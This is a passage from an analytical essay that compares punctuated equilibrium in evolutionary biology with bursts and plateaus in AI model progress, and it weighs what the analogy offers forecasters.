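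Shah and colleagues expect developers to have less reason to fund alternatives while the current approach keeps improving results, because alternatives are riskier and would waste existing equipment and skills. They admit that rising costs give developers more reason to fund them. If Shah and colleagues are right, new lines should appear mainly when the old one stalls. OpenAI released o1 while its pretraining loss was flat, which is consistent with this prediction but is only one case. In Eldredge and Gould's account, by contrast, a population splits because geography isolates it, whether or not the rest of the species is thriving.

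Species and model families differ most in what causes stasis. A species may stay the same because its environment swings back and forth, or because interbreeding erases local changes. Neither process holds back a model family, because developers keep what works and nothing makes new models revert to an older form. When a family does show no improvement, the likely reasons are a failed attempt to scale up, a test that has become too easy for the models, or several releases built on one base model. The inputs usually keep growing during these periods. Shah and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation used in the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year from 2010 to 2024.

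A palaeontologist who finds that a species has stayed the same for three million years can reasonably expect little change in the next hundred thousand. Two flat years in a model family justify much less confidence that little will change soon, because the developer may have been accumulating computing power and ideas that it has not yet combined.

### What the biological name adds

Punctuated gradualism, a term borrowed from biology, predicts that a burst of change will end and stasis will return. This is more specific than saying that the rate can change, which is true of almost any series. For OpenAI's loss, the steep fall since February 2026 should give way to another flat stretch. If the fall continues or steepens over several more base models, the term will have been the wrong description.

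Any reason to expect such a slowdown would have to come from engineering, though. gw's backlog explanation already predicts one without relying on the plankton fossils. Forecasters need to know when a burst in AI will start, how large it will be and how long it will last, but the fossil cases provide no estimates of these.

Punctuated equilibrium is more useful as a guide to where to look. It suggests watching small side lines, which a chart of each company's best model leaves out. In 2024, that would have been the right place to look for reasoning. It does not give the probability that the next large gain will come from a side line. To estimate that, a forecaster would have to count how many past gains did, and so few cases are well documented that the estimate would be very uncertain.
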